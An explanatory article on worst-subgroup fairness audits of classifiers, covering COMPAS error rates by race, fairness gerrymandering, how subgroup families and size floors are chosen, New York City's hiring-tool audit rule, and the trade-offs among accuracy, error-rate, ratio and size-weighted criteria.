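# Auditing a classifier by its worst-performing demographic subgroup

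## What a worst-subgroup audit asks and the data it uses

A worst-subgroup audit checks a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. The auditor splits the people in a dataset by attributes such as sex, race and age band, measures how well the classifier does on each subgroup, and reports the subgroup with the worst result. The overall figure can hide poor performance on a small subgroup. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of people in general but only 60% of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the records. That shortfall lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.6 of a percentage point.

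Most of these audits concern binary classifiers, which choose between two labels, positive and negative. A positive label can mark a bad outcome. In criminal justice data, it usually means that the person reoffends. A developer makes a classifier by giving a learning algorithm training data, which are records of people whose true labels the developer already knows. Because a classifier can partly memorise these records, measuring its performance accurately requires held-out data, which are records the developer did not use for training.

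### Scores, thresholds and kinds of error

Many classifiers produce a score, which a threshold then turns into a label. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Officials in Broward County, Florida, use the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and compared them with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

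The comparison covered 7,214 defendants. Of the 3,963 who did not reoffend, 1,282 had scored 5 or more. These are false positives, and the false positive rate, their share of all people whose true label is negative, is 32%. Of the 3,251 who did reoffend, 1,216 had scored 4 or less, which gives a false negative rate of 37%. Accuracy, the share of all defendants whom the score put on the correct side of the threshold, is 65%. The base rate, the share of people whose true label is positive, is 45%.

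ProPublica also published the counts by race, from which the same quantities follow for each group.

| Defendants | Number | Base rate | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,214 | 45% | 65% | 32% | 37% |
| Black | 3,696 | 51% | 64% | 45% | 28% |
| White | 2,454 | 39% | 67% | 23% | 48% |

Accuracy is slightly lower for black defendants than for white defendants. The false positive rate is much higher for black defendants, and a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. The false negative rate is higher for white defendants, although a wrongly low score favours the defendant. The gap in false positive rates also depends on the threshold. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk with the threshold at 5, and three times as likely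 when ProPublica raised it to 8.

### The audit as a formula

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which the law restricts discrimination or which the auditor decides to treat that way. An audit can use several protected attributes at once, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026) write as a list of values in their survey of the field, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A subgroup is all the people in a dataset who share a given combination of these values, such as women over 60. The subgroup family, $\mathcal{G}$, is the set of all subgroups that an audit may consider.

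Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write $m(G)$ for a classifier's performance on the records of subgroup $G$ alone. The quantity $m$ is the criterion. With accuracy as the criterion, the audit looks for

$$G_{\text{worst}} = \underset{G \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; m(G),$$

that is, the member of the family on which $m$ takes its smallest value. For a criterion where high values are bad, such as the false positive rate, the auditor looks for the largest value instead. In their own experiments Himmelreich and colleagues formed every combination of race, sex and age band that a dataset contained, computed the accuracy for each, and picked out the lowest.

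For each person, the auditor needs only the protected attributes, the true label and the classifier's decision. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that the auditor need not see the other facts that went into the decision, or even know that they exist. For example, an outsider could audit a credit scoring company's decisions even if the company had bought consumer data that it will not disclose.

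Looking for a minimum is not quite the same as testing for equality. The usual statistical definition of fairness requires every subgroup's result to lie within some small distance $\epsilon$ of the overall result:

$$|m(G) - m(\cdot)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } G,$$

where $m(\cdot)$ is the figure for the whole dataset. A classifier that is equally bad for everyone passes this test, yet its minimum is low. One that does unusually well on a single small subgroup can fail it, although nobody's result is poor.

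Anyone who applies the formula has to settle three things that it leaves open: the family, the criterion, and the treatment of uncertainty.

The family of subgroups cannot contain every possible set of people. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect classifier would then count as unfair to the set of people it got wrong, because its accuracy on them is zero. So the auditor needs a rule for which sets count, and even modest rules produce long lists. With $n$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^n$ full combinations. Himmelreich and colleagues work through a European case with three yes-or-no attributes, a three-valued gender attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which yields 2,592 subgroups before age is included.

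The COMPAS figures already show how much hangs on the criterion, since the worse-off group changes with the choice of error.

$m(G)$ is estimated from the subgroup's records, so it is uncertain when there are few of them. For a subgroup of one person, the accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. The estimate also depends on which records are used. Himmelreich and colleagues trained three models per dataset, each on two thirds of the records, but could not tell from their software which records each model had used. They therefore measured accuracy on all members of a subgroup, most of whom were in each model's training data. This was reasonable for their stated aim of testing fairness measures for small groups rather than establishing true accuracy, but the accuracies they report are probably too high.

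### Why one attribute at a time is not enough

Comparing only men with women and then one race with another, to avoid checking the long list, can fail completely, as Kearns and colleagues showed with a small constructed example. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, a follow-up by the same four researchers in the same year, retells the example with blue and green people.

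Colour and sex are independent, and the true label is a coin toss independent of both. The classifier labels a person positive only if that person is a blue man or a green woman. Suppose there are 400 people, 100 in each combination of colour and sex. In each group, the true label is positive for 50 people and negative for the other 50.

| Subgroup | Label everyone gets | False positives | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
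|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue men | Positive | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Blue women | Negative | 0 of 50 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Green men | Negative | 0 of 50 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Green women | Positive | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Pooling the cells by sex gives 100 men whose true label is negative. The classifier gives the positive label to all 50 blue men and none of the 50 green men, so the false positive rate for men is 50%. The same calculation gives 50% for women, blue people and green people, and the false negative rate is also 50% for each of these groups. An auditor who checks colour and sex separately therefore finds equal error rates, even though the false positive rates for combinations of the two range from 0% to 100%. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party.

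The last column of the table shows that accuracy is 50% in all four cells, so an audit based on accuracy would find nothing wrong here, however finely it divided people. In other cases, accuracy can reveal differences between subgroups. If the classifier were instead correct for every blue man, every green woman, and half of everyone else, its accuracy would be 75% for men, for women, for blue people and for green people, but only 50% for blue women and green men.

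A classifier that assigns labels by colour and sex alone is contrived, but hidden differences between subgroups also occur in classifiers that nobody designed to conceal anything. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) used four real datasets, covering crime rates in US communities, law students, school pupils and income. They trained classifiers to have roughly equal false positive rates on each protected attribute taken singly, and often found subgroups, defined by several attributes together, where the rates still differed. They measured these rates on the same records they had trained on, so the results describe those datasets and not how the classifiers would treat new people.

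*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made error rates at the intersections of demographic groups prominent. It tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each person's skin on a six-point dermatological scale, then merged the grades into two groups, lighter and darker.

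In spring 2017, Microsoft's service had an error rate of 6.3% overall, 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin. The rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women, but only 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 6.0% for darker-skinned men, so the figures for women and for people with darker skin each averaged a high rate with a much lower one. The other two services did worse on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. None of the three had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Face++ had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker-skinned men, so darker skin alone cannot explain its errors.

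(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of a given label's recipients who should not have received it. The published numbers behave like the plain share of each group that the service got wrong: weight the rates for women and men by their numbers and the overall rate comes back.)

Buolamwini and Gebru fixed four subgroups in advance, each with a few hundred people, so they could find the worst-performing one from a table without a search.

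### The datasets

Most research on finding the worst subgroup uses tabular data, with one row per person, and the same few public datasets recur. Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, complained that most papers on fairness methods test them on a handful of datasets at most, and packaged 20 datasets with their protected attributes already marked. Later papers still use the familiar datasets. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses Adult, COMPAS, MEPS and German credit, and *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) uses those four and a set of bank marketing records.

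| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Records | Protected attributes marked by Hirzel and Feffer | Others on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 a year | 48,842 | Race, sex | Age, marital status |
| COMPAS | New arrest within two years | 6,172 or 7,214 | Sex, race | Age |
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | Personal status (includes sex), age | Foreign worker |
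| Taiwan credit default | Default on credit card payment | 30,000 | Sex | Age, marital status, education |
| MEPS | Ten or more medical visits | 16,578 to 18,849 | Race | Age, sex |

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) holds records from the 1994 US census database. About 24% of the people in it earn more than $50,000, so a program that answered "no" for everyone would be 76% accurate. The two credit datasets come from the same repository. *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) records the bills and repayments of card holders in Taiwan from April to September 2005. *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes a table that weights calling a bad risk good five times as heavily as calling a good risk bad, whereas plain accuracy weights the two mistakes equally. MEPS is the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health and medical spending that follows a new panel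 of people each year, which is why the table gives a range. The usual version comes from the software toolkit AIF360, which sets the dividing line at ten visits and reduces race to white and non-white.

Papers that name the same dataset may use different records. ProPublica's 7,214 defendants are those with two full years of follow-up, and its smaller sample of 6,172 leaves out people whose case details were missing. Kearns and colleagues, in their empirical study, cut Adult to 2,021 records to make the two labels about equally common. Protected attributes vary as well. Himmelreich and colleagues started from Hirzel and Feffer's list and added age, sex and race wherever a dataset of individuals recorded them, so in MEPS they compare groups defined by race, sex and decade of age combined, rather than two racial groups. According to *South German Credit* (2019), the corrected version of German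 credit, a person's sex cannot be recovered from the original dataset's combined code for sex and marital status.

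## Which combinations of attributes count as a subgroup

An audit can only report a subgroup that its family contains, so the choice of family limits the answer before anyone computes an accuracy.

### Cells and conjunctions

The simplest family of subgroups specifies a value for every protected attribute, so each person belongs to exactly one subgroup, or cell, such as black women in their thirties. Himmelreich and colleagues defined their subgroups this way, partly because statistical tests on many subgroups are simpler when the subgroups don't overlap.

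A conjunction joins conditions with "and" but may leave some attributes open. "Women", "women over 60" and "black women over 60" are all conjunctions, and one person can belong to all three. To count them, note that each attribute offers one more option than it has values, because the auditor can also leave it open. Multiply the options together, then subtract the one case where every attribute is open, which is just the whole dataset. For $k$ attributes, where attribute $j$ has $v_j$ values, the number of conjunctions is

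$$N = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (v_j + 1) - 1.$$

The Adult dataset has five race categories, two sexes and ages that span nine decades. A conjunction can specify or omit each attribute, which gives 6 × 3 × 10 − 1 = 179 conjunctions after excluding the one that omits all three. Adding education (16 levels) and marital status (7 categories) raises the count to 180 × 17 × 8 − 1 = 24,479.

Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate speech policy as an example. ProPublica reported in 2017 that the policy protected any group defined by a conjunction of attributes such as race, sex, religious affiliation and serious disability, so it covered black women as a class of their own.

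The groups that suffer discrimination are often conjunctions of only a few attributes. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma, who face discrimination in housing. Their European example has 2,592 cells, and Hungarian Roma are spread across 24 of them because each cell also specifies gender and three yes-or-no attributes. The same attributes produce 14,039 conjunctions, one of which is "Hungarian Roma".

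For accuracy and error rates, however, the worst cell is always at least as bad as the worst shorter conjunction, provided there are no further restrictions on subgroups. The accuracy for black women is the average of the accuracies for black women in each decade of age, weighted by their numbers, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. But the worst cell may be tiny. Shorter conjunctions start to matter when the auditor sets a size floor, the minimum number of people in a subgroup. With a floor of 100, an audit might have to skip black women in their eighties but could still report results for all black women, or for all women in their eighties.

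A wider family of subgroups allows a condition to include several values of one attribute, as in "black or Hispanic, and under 25". Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) search subgroups of this form in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. An attribute with $v$ values has $2^v - 1$ options, so the number of subgroups grows very quickly.

| Rule for forming subgroups of Adult | Race, sex and age decade | With education and marital status |
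|---|---|---|
| Fix every attribute (cells) | 90 | 10,080 |
| Fix one or more attributes (conjunctions) | 179 | 24,479 |
| Allow several values per attribute | 47,522 | About 396 billion |

Checking 396 billion subgroups individually is impractical, so auditors who use families this large need a search method that skips most of the subgroups. Boxer and colleagues can also subtract a penalty for each value in a subgroup's description, which favours shorter descriptions.

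### Threshold functions

A threshold function gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weights add up to at least a cut-off. Suppose a person gets one point for being a woman, one for being over 60 and one for being non-white. A cut-off of three includes only non-white women over 60, which is an ordinary conjunction, while a cut-off of two includes everyone with at least two of the three characteristics, a group that no single conjunction describes. Kearns and colleagues used threshold functions with 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime in US communities. These functions also work on numbers such as age in years, so the auditor does not have to divide age into bands.

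Every conjunction can be written as a threshold function, so a complete search over threshold functions finds a subgroup on which the classifier performs at least as badly as on the worst conjunction. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, still prefer conjunctions because they want an audit to identify one disadvantaged subgroup, and a threshold function can return a mixture of several subgroups or parts of them. A clear description of the subgroup also helps whoever has to design a remedy. Conjunctions require the auditor to divide age into bands, but Němeček and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since most protected attributes are already discrete or have a meaningful dividing line, such as age 40 in US employment cases.

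Threshold functions still exclude some sets, such as the combined set of blue men and green women in the fairness gerrymandering example. No choice of weights for colour and sex selects exactly that set, although each group is in the family on its own. Kearns and colleagues want some limit like this because a large dataset gives reliable figures for every subgroup in a family only if the family is not too complex.

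### Age bands, merged categories and size floors

Two auditors who both choose conjunctions of race, sex and age can still end up with different sets of subgroups, because they can divide the attributes into different categories. Suppose a dataset has 500 people in their fifties, 50 of them aged 58 or 59, and 500 in their sixties, 50 of them aged 60 to 62. The classifier's accuracy is 60% for the people aged 58 to 62 on each side of 60, and 90% for everyone else. Both decades then have an accuracy of 87%, and an audit by decade finds nothing unusual. An audit that used an age band of 58 to 62 would find the 60% accuracy.

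Himmelreich and colleagues grouped ages differently across datasets. They kept the three age groups that came with COMPAS (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). For German credit, they used the two ranges in Hirzel and Feffer's software, divided at 25. Where a dataset gave only ages in years and the software set no ranges, they grouped people by decade. In the law school data, they merged the youngest two decades because each had fewer than five people. On Adult, their least accurate subgroup was white men in their fifties. Their audit of German credit could not have reported a subgroup of people in their fifties, because its ranges grouped them with everyone else over 25.

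Merging race categories can hide which group has the most errors. In the MEPS health data, with race reduced to white and non-white, Himmelreich and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest for non-white women in their eighties in two of three panels. This subgroup had 146 people in one panel and 142 in the other. The merged category cannot show whether the errors fall mainly on black women, Asian women or others. However, merging may allow two categories that are each below the minimum size to meet it together.

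Himmelreich and colleagues set no minimum subgroup size when they looked for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy. In the German credit data, which covers 1,000 people, that subgroup was two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under. In COMPAS, it was six Native American men aged 25 to 45. A minimum size of ten would have excluded both, and a different subgroup would have ranked worst in each dataset.

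A minimum subgroup size also leaves the classifier unchecked on the smallest groups. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so a group with few records may be large in the population. Němeček and colleagues accept that neglecting small subgroups is a real flaw in the statistical approach, but see merit in checking every subgroup that has enough data. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. This avoids a sharp cut-off but still makes small groups count for less.

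### New York City's rule on hiring tools

New York City's regulations specify both a family of subgroups and a minimum subgroup size. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor computes each category's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest category's rate to get the impact ratio. The audit compares selection rates rather than accuracy because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

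The categories come from a federal reporting form, which lists two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups. An audit must give ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. This makes 23 categories, which matches the number of conjunctions from the formula (3 × 8 − 1). The categories do not include age or disability.

The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include the reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate, so a reader could still calculate the missing ratio.

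The notice includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which this option changes the worst category. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving them the lowest impact ratio, 0.789. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could exclude them. The lowest ratio would then be 0.806, for black men, 95 of whom were selected out of 226. One argument for excluding so small a group is that selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

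But a floor set as a percentage does not guarantee enough people. The notice's other example has only 168 applicants, so a category needs only four members to meet the 2% floor. The lowest ratio in that example, 0.33 for Asian women, is based on twelve people, three of whom scored above the median. In a dataset of a million applicants, the same rule would let an auditor exclude a category of 19,000. A minimum number of people would work better.

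The rule is still in force. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists it as adopted, effective July 5, 2023, and the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) described the law as in effect in August 2026. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists faulty complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement generally, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

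### Adding attributes that are not protected

Some auditors also form subgroups from attributes such as education, prior offences or the quality of a photograph. The line between sensitive attributes and others is partly a matter of choice. Some auditors treat marital status as an ordinary background fact, while Himmelreich and colleagues list it as a sensitive attribute.

1. A classifier's errors depend on facts other than race, sex and age.
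2. The errors can fall on one part of a protected group while the group as a whole gets an ordinary result.
3. A family built only from protected attributes does not contain that part as a subgroup, so the audit cannot report it.
4. Poor treatment of part of a protected group is worth finding even if the rest of the group does well.

If all four hold, the family should include the other attributes. The first is hardly in dispute, and the third follows from the definition of a family. Boxer and colleagues offer evidence for the second from COMPAS. They treated defendants aged 25 and over as the protected class and found that, overall, these defendants reoffended about as often as younger ones with similar risk scores. But among men with no more than five prior offences, the older men reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores, so the score overstated the older men's risk relative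 to the younger men's. An audit by age and sex alone could not examine these men separately, because it does not divide defendants by prior offences.

The fourth premise is a judgement about what an audit is for. One objection to it is that the worst subgroup may no longer be demographic. If that subgroup is "people with blurry photographs", the auditor has found an engineering fault that may have nothing to do with discrimination. Requiring every subgroup to include at least one protected attribute does little to prevent this. In the Adult dataset, it would remove only 135 of the 24,479 conjunctions, counting education and marital status as unprotected. The protected attribute may also have little effect on the classifier's performance. For example, "women with blurry photographs" could be the worst subgroup even though the classifier performs almost as badly on men with blurry photographs.

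Boxer and colleagues take a better approach by comparing each subgroup of the protected class with people outside the class who match it on the other attributes. For example, they compare older men with few prior offences to younger men with equally few. A fault that affects both groups equally then doesn't show up as a difference between them.

Another objection is that the added attribute may be a legitimate predictor. People with many prior offences reoffend more often, so a score that uses criminal history will rate them as high-risk, including those who never reoffend. A high false positive rate among them may show only that the score uses this history. Comparing people with similar records also addresses this objection, but it assumes that records reflect conduct equally well for every group. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the comparison hides that difference.

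Adding attributes also increases the number of subgroups and leaves fewer people in each. In the Adult dataset, the 90 cells defined by race, sex and age decade average 543 people each, while the 10,080 cells that also fix education and marital status average fewer than five. Adding any attribute, even a coin toss, also tends to lower the minimum accuracy. If an auditor splits the worst subgroup at random, one of the halves will have an accuracy equal to or below that of the whole. A lower minimum after adding an attribute therefore doesn't show on its own that the attribute matters.

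This last problem affects how to read a recent audit of face analysis. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested models that label a face as male or female. They formed one family of subgroups from demographic attributes, one from visual conditions such as lighting and blur, and one from combinations of both. For two of their three photograph collections, they measured brightness and sharpness by computer and divided each by rank into low, medium and high. For the third, CelebA, they used existing labels such as eyeglasses and hats. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.

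| Photograph collection | Overall accuracy | Worst group by visual condition alone | Worst group by combined attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 86.59% (bright lighting) | 65.91% |
| FairFace | 92.78% | 83.38% (low image quality) | 71.74% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 89.31% (blurry) | 91.43% |

On UTKFace, the worst combination has an accuracy of 65.91%, 26 points below the overall accuracy. The paper doesn't report the worst accuracy for groups defined by demographic attributes alone, so readers can't tell how much of the gap appeared only when Aslam and colleagues added visual conditions. Dividing the data into smaller groups would by itself be expected to produce part of the gap. The paper also doesn't give the size of the worst group, which could be as small as 44 people, with 29 labelled correctly.

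The CelebA row shows how a minimum group size or a change of attributes can raise the worst reported accuracy. Accuracy on the blurry photographs is 89.31%, so dividing them further must leave at least one piece at 89.31% or lower, yet the worst combination scores 91.43%. Presumably the minimum size excluded that piece, or the combinations did not use blur. Aslam and colleagues did exclude groups below a minimum size, but they did not state that size in the paper.

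### When the protected attributes are missing

Many datasets do not record race or sex, often for privacy reasons, so none of these demographic families can be built from them. Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *Mining the Minoria*, look for likely groups using the attributes that remain. Their method computes a weighted sum of those attributes for each person and searches for weights that make the sums highly skewed, with most people bunched together and a few in a long tail. They measure skew as three times the difference between the mean and median, divided by the standard deviation. If the classifier does poorly in the tail, a human expert looks at the people it misclassified there and decides whether they form a socially meaningful group. In an invented example using basketball players' heights and salaries, the tail consists mostly of women.

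The tail of a weighted sum is also a threshold function, but over unprotected attributes. It can pick out a demographic group only if the group differs from everyone else in those attributes. If women and men had the same heights and salaries, no weights would separate them.

To test the method, Dehghankar and Asudeh hid a protected attribute and then checked whether the tails contained the group they were looking for. One dataset had 400 applications to US universities, with sex hidden and the sums formed from an entrance exam score and grades. The classifier was 70% accurate overall and 61% accurate in the most extreme tenth, which had 2 women per man, compared with 1.1 in the whole dataset. This is thin evidence, because a tenth of the data is only 40 people and the most extreme fifth had only 0.8 women per man.

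The results on larger datasets were mixed. On Adult, three of the five most promising sets of weights led to high-error tails with a raised share of women. On COMPAS, two of five pointed to white defendants, the group Dehghankar and Asudeh had chosen to look for. On a set of diabetes records, the share of women rose as the tail was narrowed to the worst errors, but women remained a minority, and Dehghankar and Asudeh concede that an expert might not have recognised sex as the common factor. They could check all these tails against the hidden attribute, but an auditor whose data lacks it would have to rely on the expert's judgement or collect the attribute for at least the people in the tail.

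## Accuracy, error rates and ranking quality as the criterion

The criterion auditors choose after defining a family of subgroups can change which subgroup performs worst, as it did with the COMPAS scores. In the invented example below, a hospital uses a classifier to decide which of 2,000 people to call in for further tests, and a positive label means the person has a disease. The family contains three age bands. True positives are ill people whom the classifier flags, and true negatives are healthy people whom it does not flag.

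| Age band | People | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Accuracy | False negative rate | Size-weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 100 | 36 | 14 | 14 | 36 | 72% | 28% | −0.65 |
| 50 to 70 | 1,000 | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 | 80% | 20% | −2.50 |
| Under 50 | 900 | 27 | 63 | 9 | 801 | 92% | 70% | +3.15 |
| All | 2,000 | 303 | 137 | 163 | 1,397 | 85% | 31% | 0 |

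Accuracy is lowest for the over-70s. The false negative rate is highest for the under-50s, where the classifier misses 63 of the 90 people who are ill. The last column shows each subgroup's difference from the overall accuracy, multiplied by its share of the 2,000 people. On this measure, people aged 50 to 70 have the largest shortfall because they make up half of the dataset.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, found a similar dependence in records of 30,510 heart attack patients. They searched for subgroups in each of six models that predict death within 30 days, using three criteria: the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate), precision (the share of positive labels that are correct), and calibration (how closely predicted risk matches observed risk). Age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart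 failure helped define the subgroups under all three criteria. The searches by calibration also consistently split patients by US enrollment and time to treatment, while those by true positive rate relied mainly on the shared attributes.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy suits an audit in which false positives and false negatives do about the same harm. But some subgroups are much easier to label than others, which makes accuracy a weaker criterion.

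Let $p$ be a subgroup's base rate. Labelling everyone positive is right for a share $p$ of the members, and labelling everyone negative is right for $1-p$. A program that always gives the commoner label therefore has an accuracy of

$$\max(p,\; 1-p).$$

Always predicting the more common outcome gives 55% accuracy in a subgroup with a base rate of 45%, and 90% in one with a base rate of 10%. This baseline is lowest, at 50%, when outcomes are evenly split. An audit that looks for the lowest accuracy will therefore tend to report subgroups with evenly split outcomes, whose members need not be disadvantaged.

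In the hospital example, half of the over-70s are ill, so giving them all the same label would be right for 50% of them, and the classifier raises this to 72%. For the under-50s, it only raises 90% to 92%. The classifier removes 44% of the mistakes that the simple rule would make on the over-70s, 33% for people aged 50 to 70, and 20% for the under-50s, so this measure ranks the groups in the opposite order to accuracy.

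The effect also matters for the COMPAS figures. Accuracy is 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants, but the starting points are 51% and 61%. The score therefore improves on its starting point about twice as much for black defendants, by 13 percentage points compared with 6.

A better classifier would not necessarily close such gaps. If the available facts give a person a 60% chance of being ill, even the best possible label is wrong 40% of the time. A subgroup with many people near 50% will have low accuracy however much data the developer collects. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six ways in which data can differ between subgroups, and found that the best possible prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. They suggest reweighting the whole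 population to resemble the subgroup, for example in medical history, and then comparing performance on the two. If the results match, the difference in medical history can explain the low accuracy. But they warn that a poorly fitted model can also pass this comparison.

Base rates also affect accuracy when the classifier makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, because

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - p \cdot \text{FNR} - (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR},$$

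where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays. It found 47% of the enlarged hearts and was right about 94% of the other images. An algorithm sorted the images into 15 clusters by visual similarity and the classifier's output, with base rates from 8% to 61%. If the classifier had made mistakes at its overall rates in every cluster, accuracy would still have fallen from 90% at the lowest base rate to 65% at the highest. The observed range was 92% to 61%. The error rates did in fact differ widely between clusters, but the accuracies alone could not have revealed this.

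In the same study, accuracy was 83% for black patients, 86% for Asian patients and 87% for white patients. But the classifier found 60% of the enlarged hearts among black patients, compared with 48% among Asian patients and 43% among white patients. If the harm that matters is a missed illness, black patients had the best result.

### Gaps and ratios

Some auditors report how far a subgroup's accuracy falls below the overall accuracy, or divide the subgroup's accuracy by that of the best subgroup. Both methods compare every subgroup with the same number, so the same subgroup still comes last. But they change the reported figure, and so can change whether a classifier passes a fixed limit.

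A gap measures how much worse the decisions are for a subgroup than for the population as a whole. It can understate the subgroup's disadvantage when the subgroup is large, because the subgroup's results make up much of the overall figure. Suppose accuracy is 70% for a subgroup containing 80% of the people and 95% for everyone else. Overall accuracy is then 75%, so the subgroup's gap is only 5 points, although its accuracy is 25 points lower than everyone else's.

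Ratios suit complaints that one group is so many times less likely than another to get a job or a loan. New York City's rule on hiring tools uses them this way. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposes dividing the smallest value among the subgroups by the largest, so a ratio of 1 means all subgroups have the same value. The paper applies this to a classifier that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Among students who did pass, the classifier wrongly predicted failure for 0.24% of Asian women and 6.53% of black men, which gives a ratio of 0.036.

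The same results can be stated as true positive rates of 99.76% and 93.47%, whose ratio of 0.94 makes the disparity look less extreme. Under a limit of 0.8, which US regulators apply to selection rates, the classifier would fail on false negative rates and pass on true positive rates. The difference is 6.3 percentage points either way. Ratios of small error rates can therefore exaggerate a disparity, and the ratio is undefined if the largest rate is zero.

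Ratios can also make a disparity look too small. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that the ratio of the best subgroup's result to the worst's can be used with any performance measure, including AUC, a measure of ranking quality described below. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1, so a subgroup whose scores rank no better than chance would still have half the AUC of a subgroup ranked perfectly.

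### Size-weighted gaps

Kearns and colleagues write their size-weighted gap as

$$\alpha(G)\,\lvert m(G) - m(\cdot)\rvert.$$

When $m$ is accuracy or the share of people who receive a positive label, $\alpha(G)$ is the subgroup's share of the population. When $m$ is the false positive rate, $\alpha(G)$ is the share of the population that is in the subgroup and has a negative true label, since only these people can be false positives.

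The weighted figure measures extra mistakes. At the overall accuracy of 85%, the classifier would make 150 mistakes on the 1,000 people aged 50 to 70. It makes 200, and dividing the 50 extra mistakes by 2,000 people gives the 2.5 points in the table. It makes only 13 extra mistakes among the over-70s. A hospital that could improve the classifier for only one age band would have reason to consider this figure when choosing which one.

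The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of each gap. When subgroups divide up a population without overlapping, their signed gaps add up to zero, so in the example the under-50s' 3.15-point lead equals the other two subgroups' shortfalls combined. With the bars in place, the under-50s count as the "worst" subgroup even though they have the highest accuracy. They also have the largest weighted gap in false positive rates, 3.8 points, because their rate is only 1% against 10% overall. An auditor looking for disadvantaged people should keep the sign.

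Small subgroups pose another problem. Himmelreich and colleagues, who also object to the weighting on grounds of justice, point out that with a limit of 0.01, a subgroup with less than 1% of the population passes even if the classifier is wrong about every member. They also consider a subgroup with 15% accuracy when overall accuracy is 85%. If it makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the auditor collects more records until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, with overall accuracy held fixed, although the classifier treats its members no differently. (The paper prints 0.014, which is a slip.)

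### False positive and false negative rates

Error rates are better criteria than accuracy when one kind of mistake, such as missing an ill person, does much more harm than the other. However, each rate is calculated only from people who share a true label, so the sample is smaller. The false negative rate for the 900 under-50s, for example, is calculated from only the 90 who are ill.

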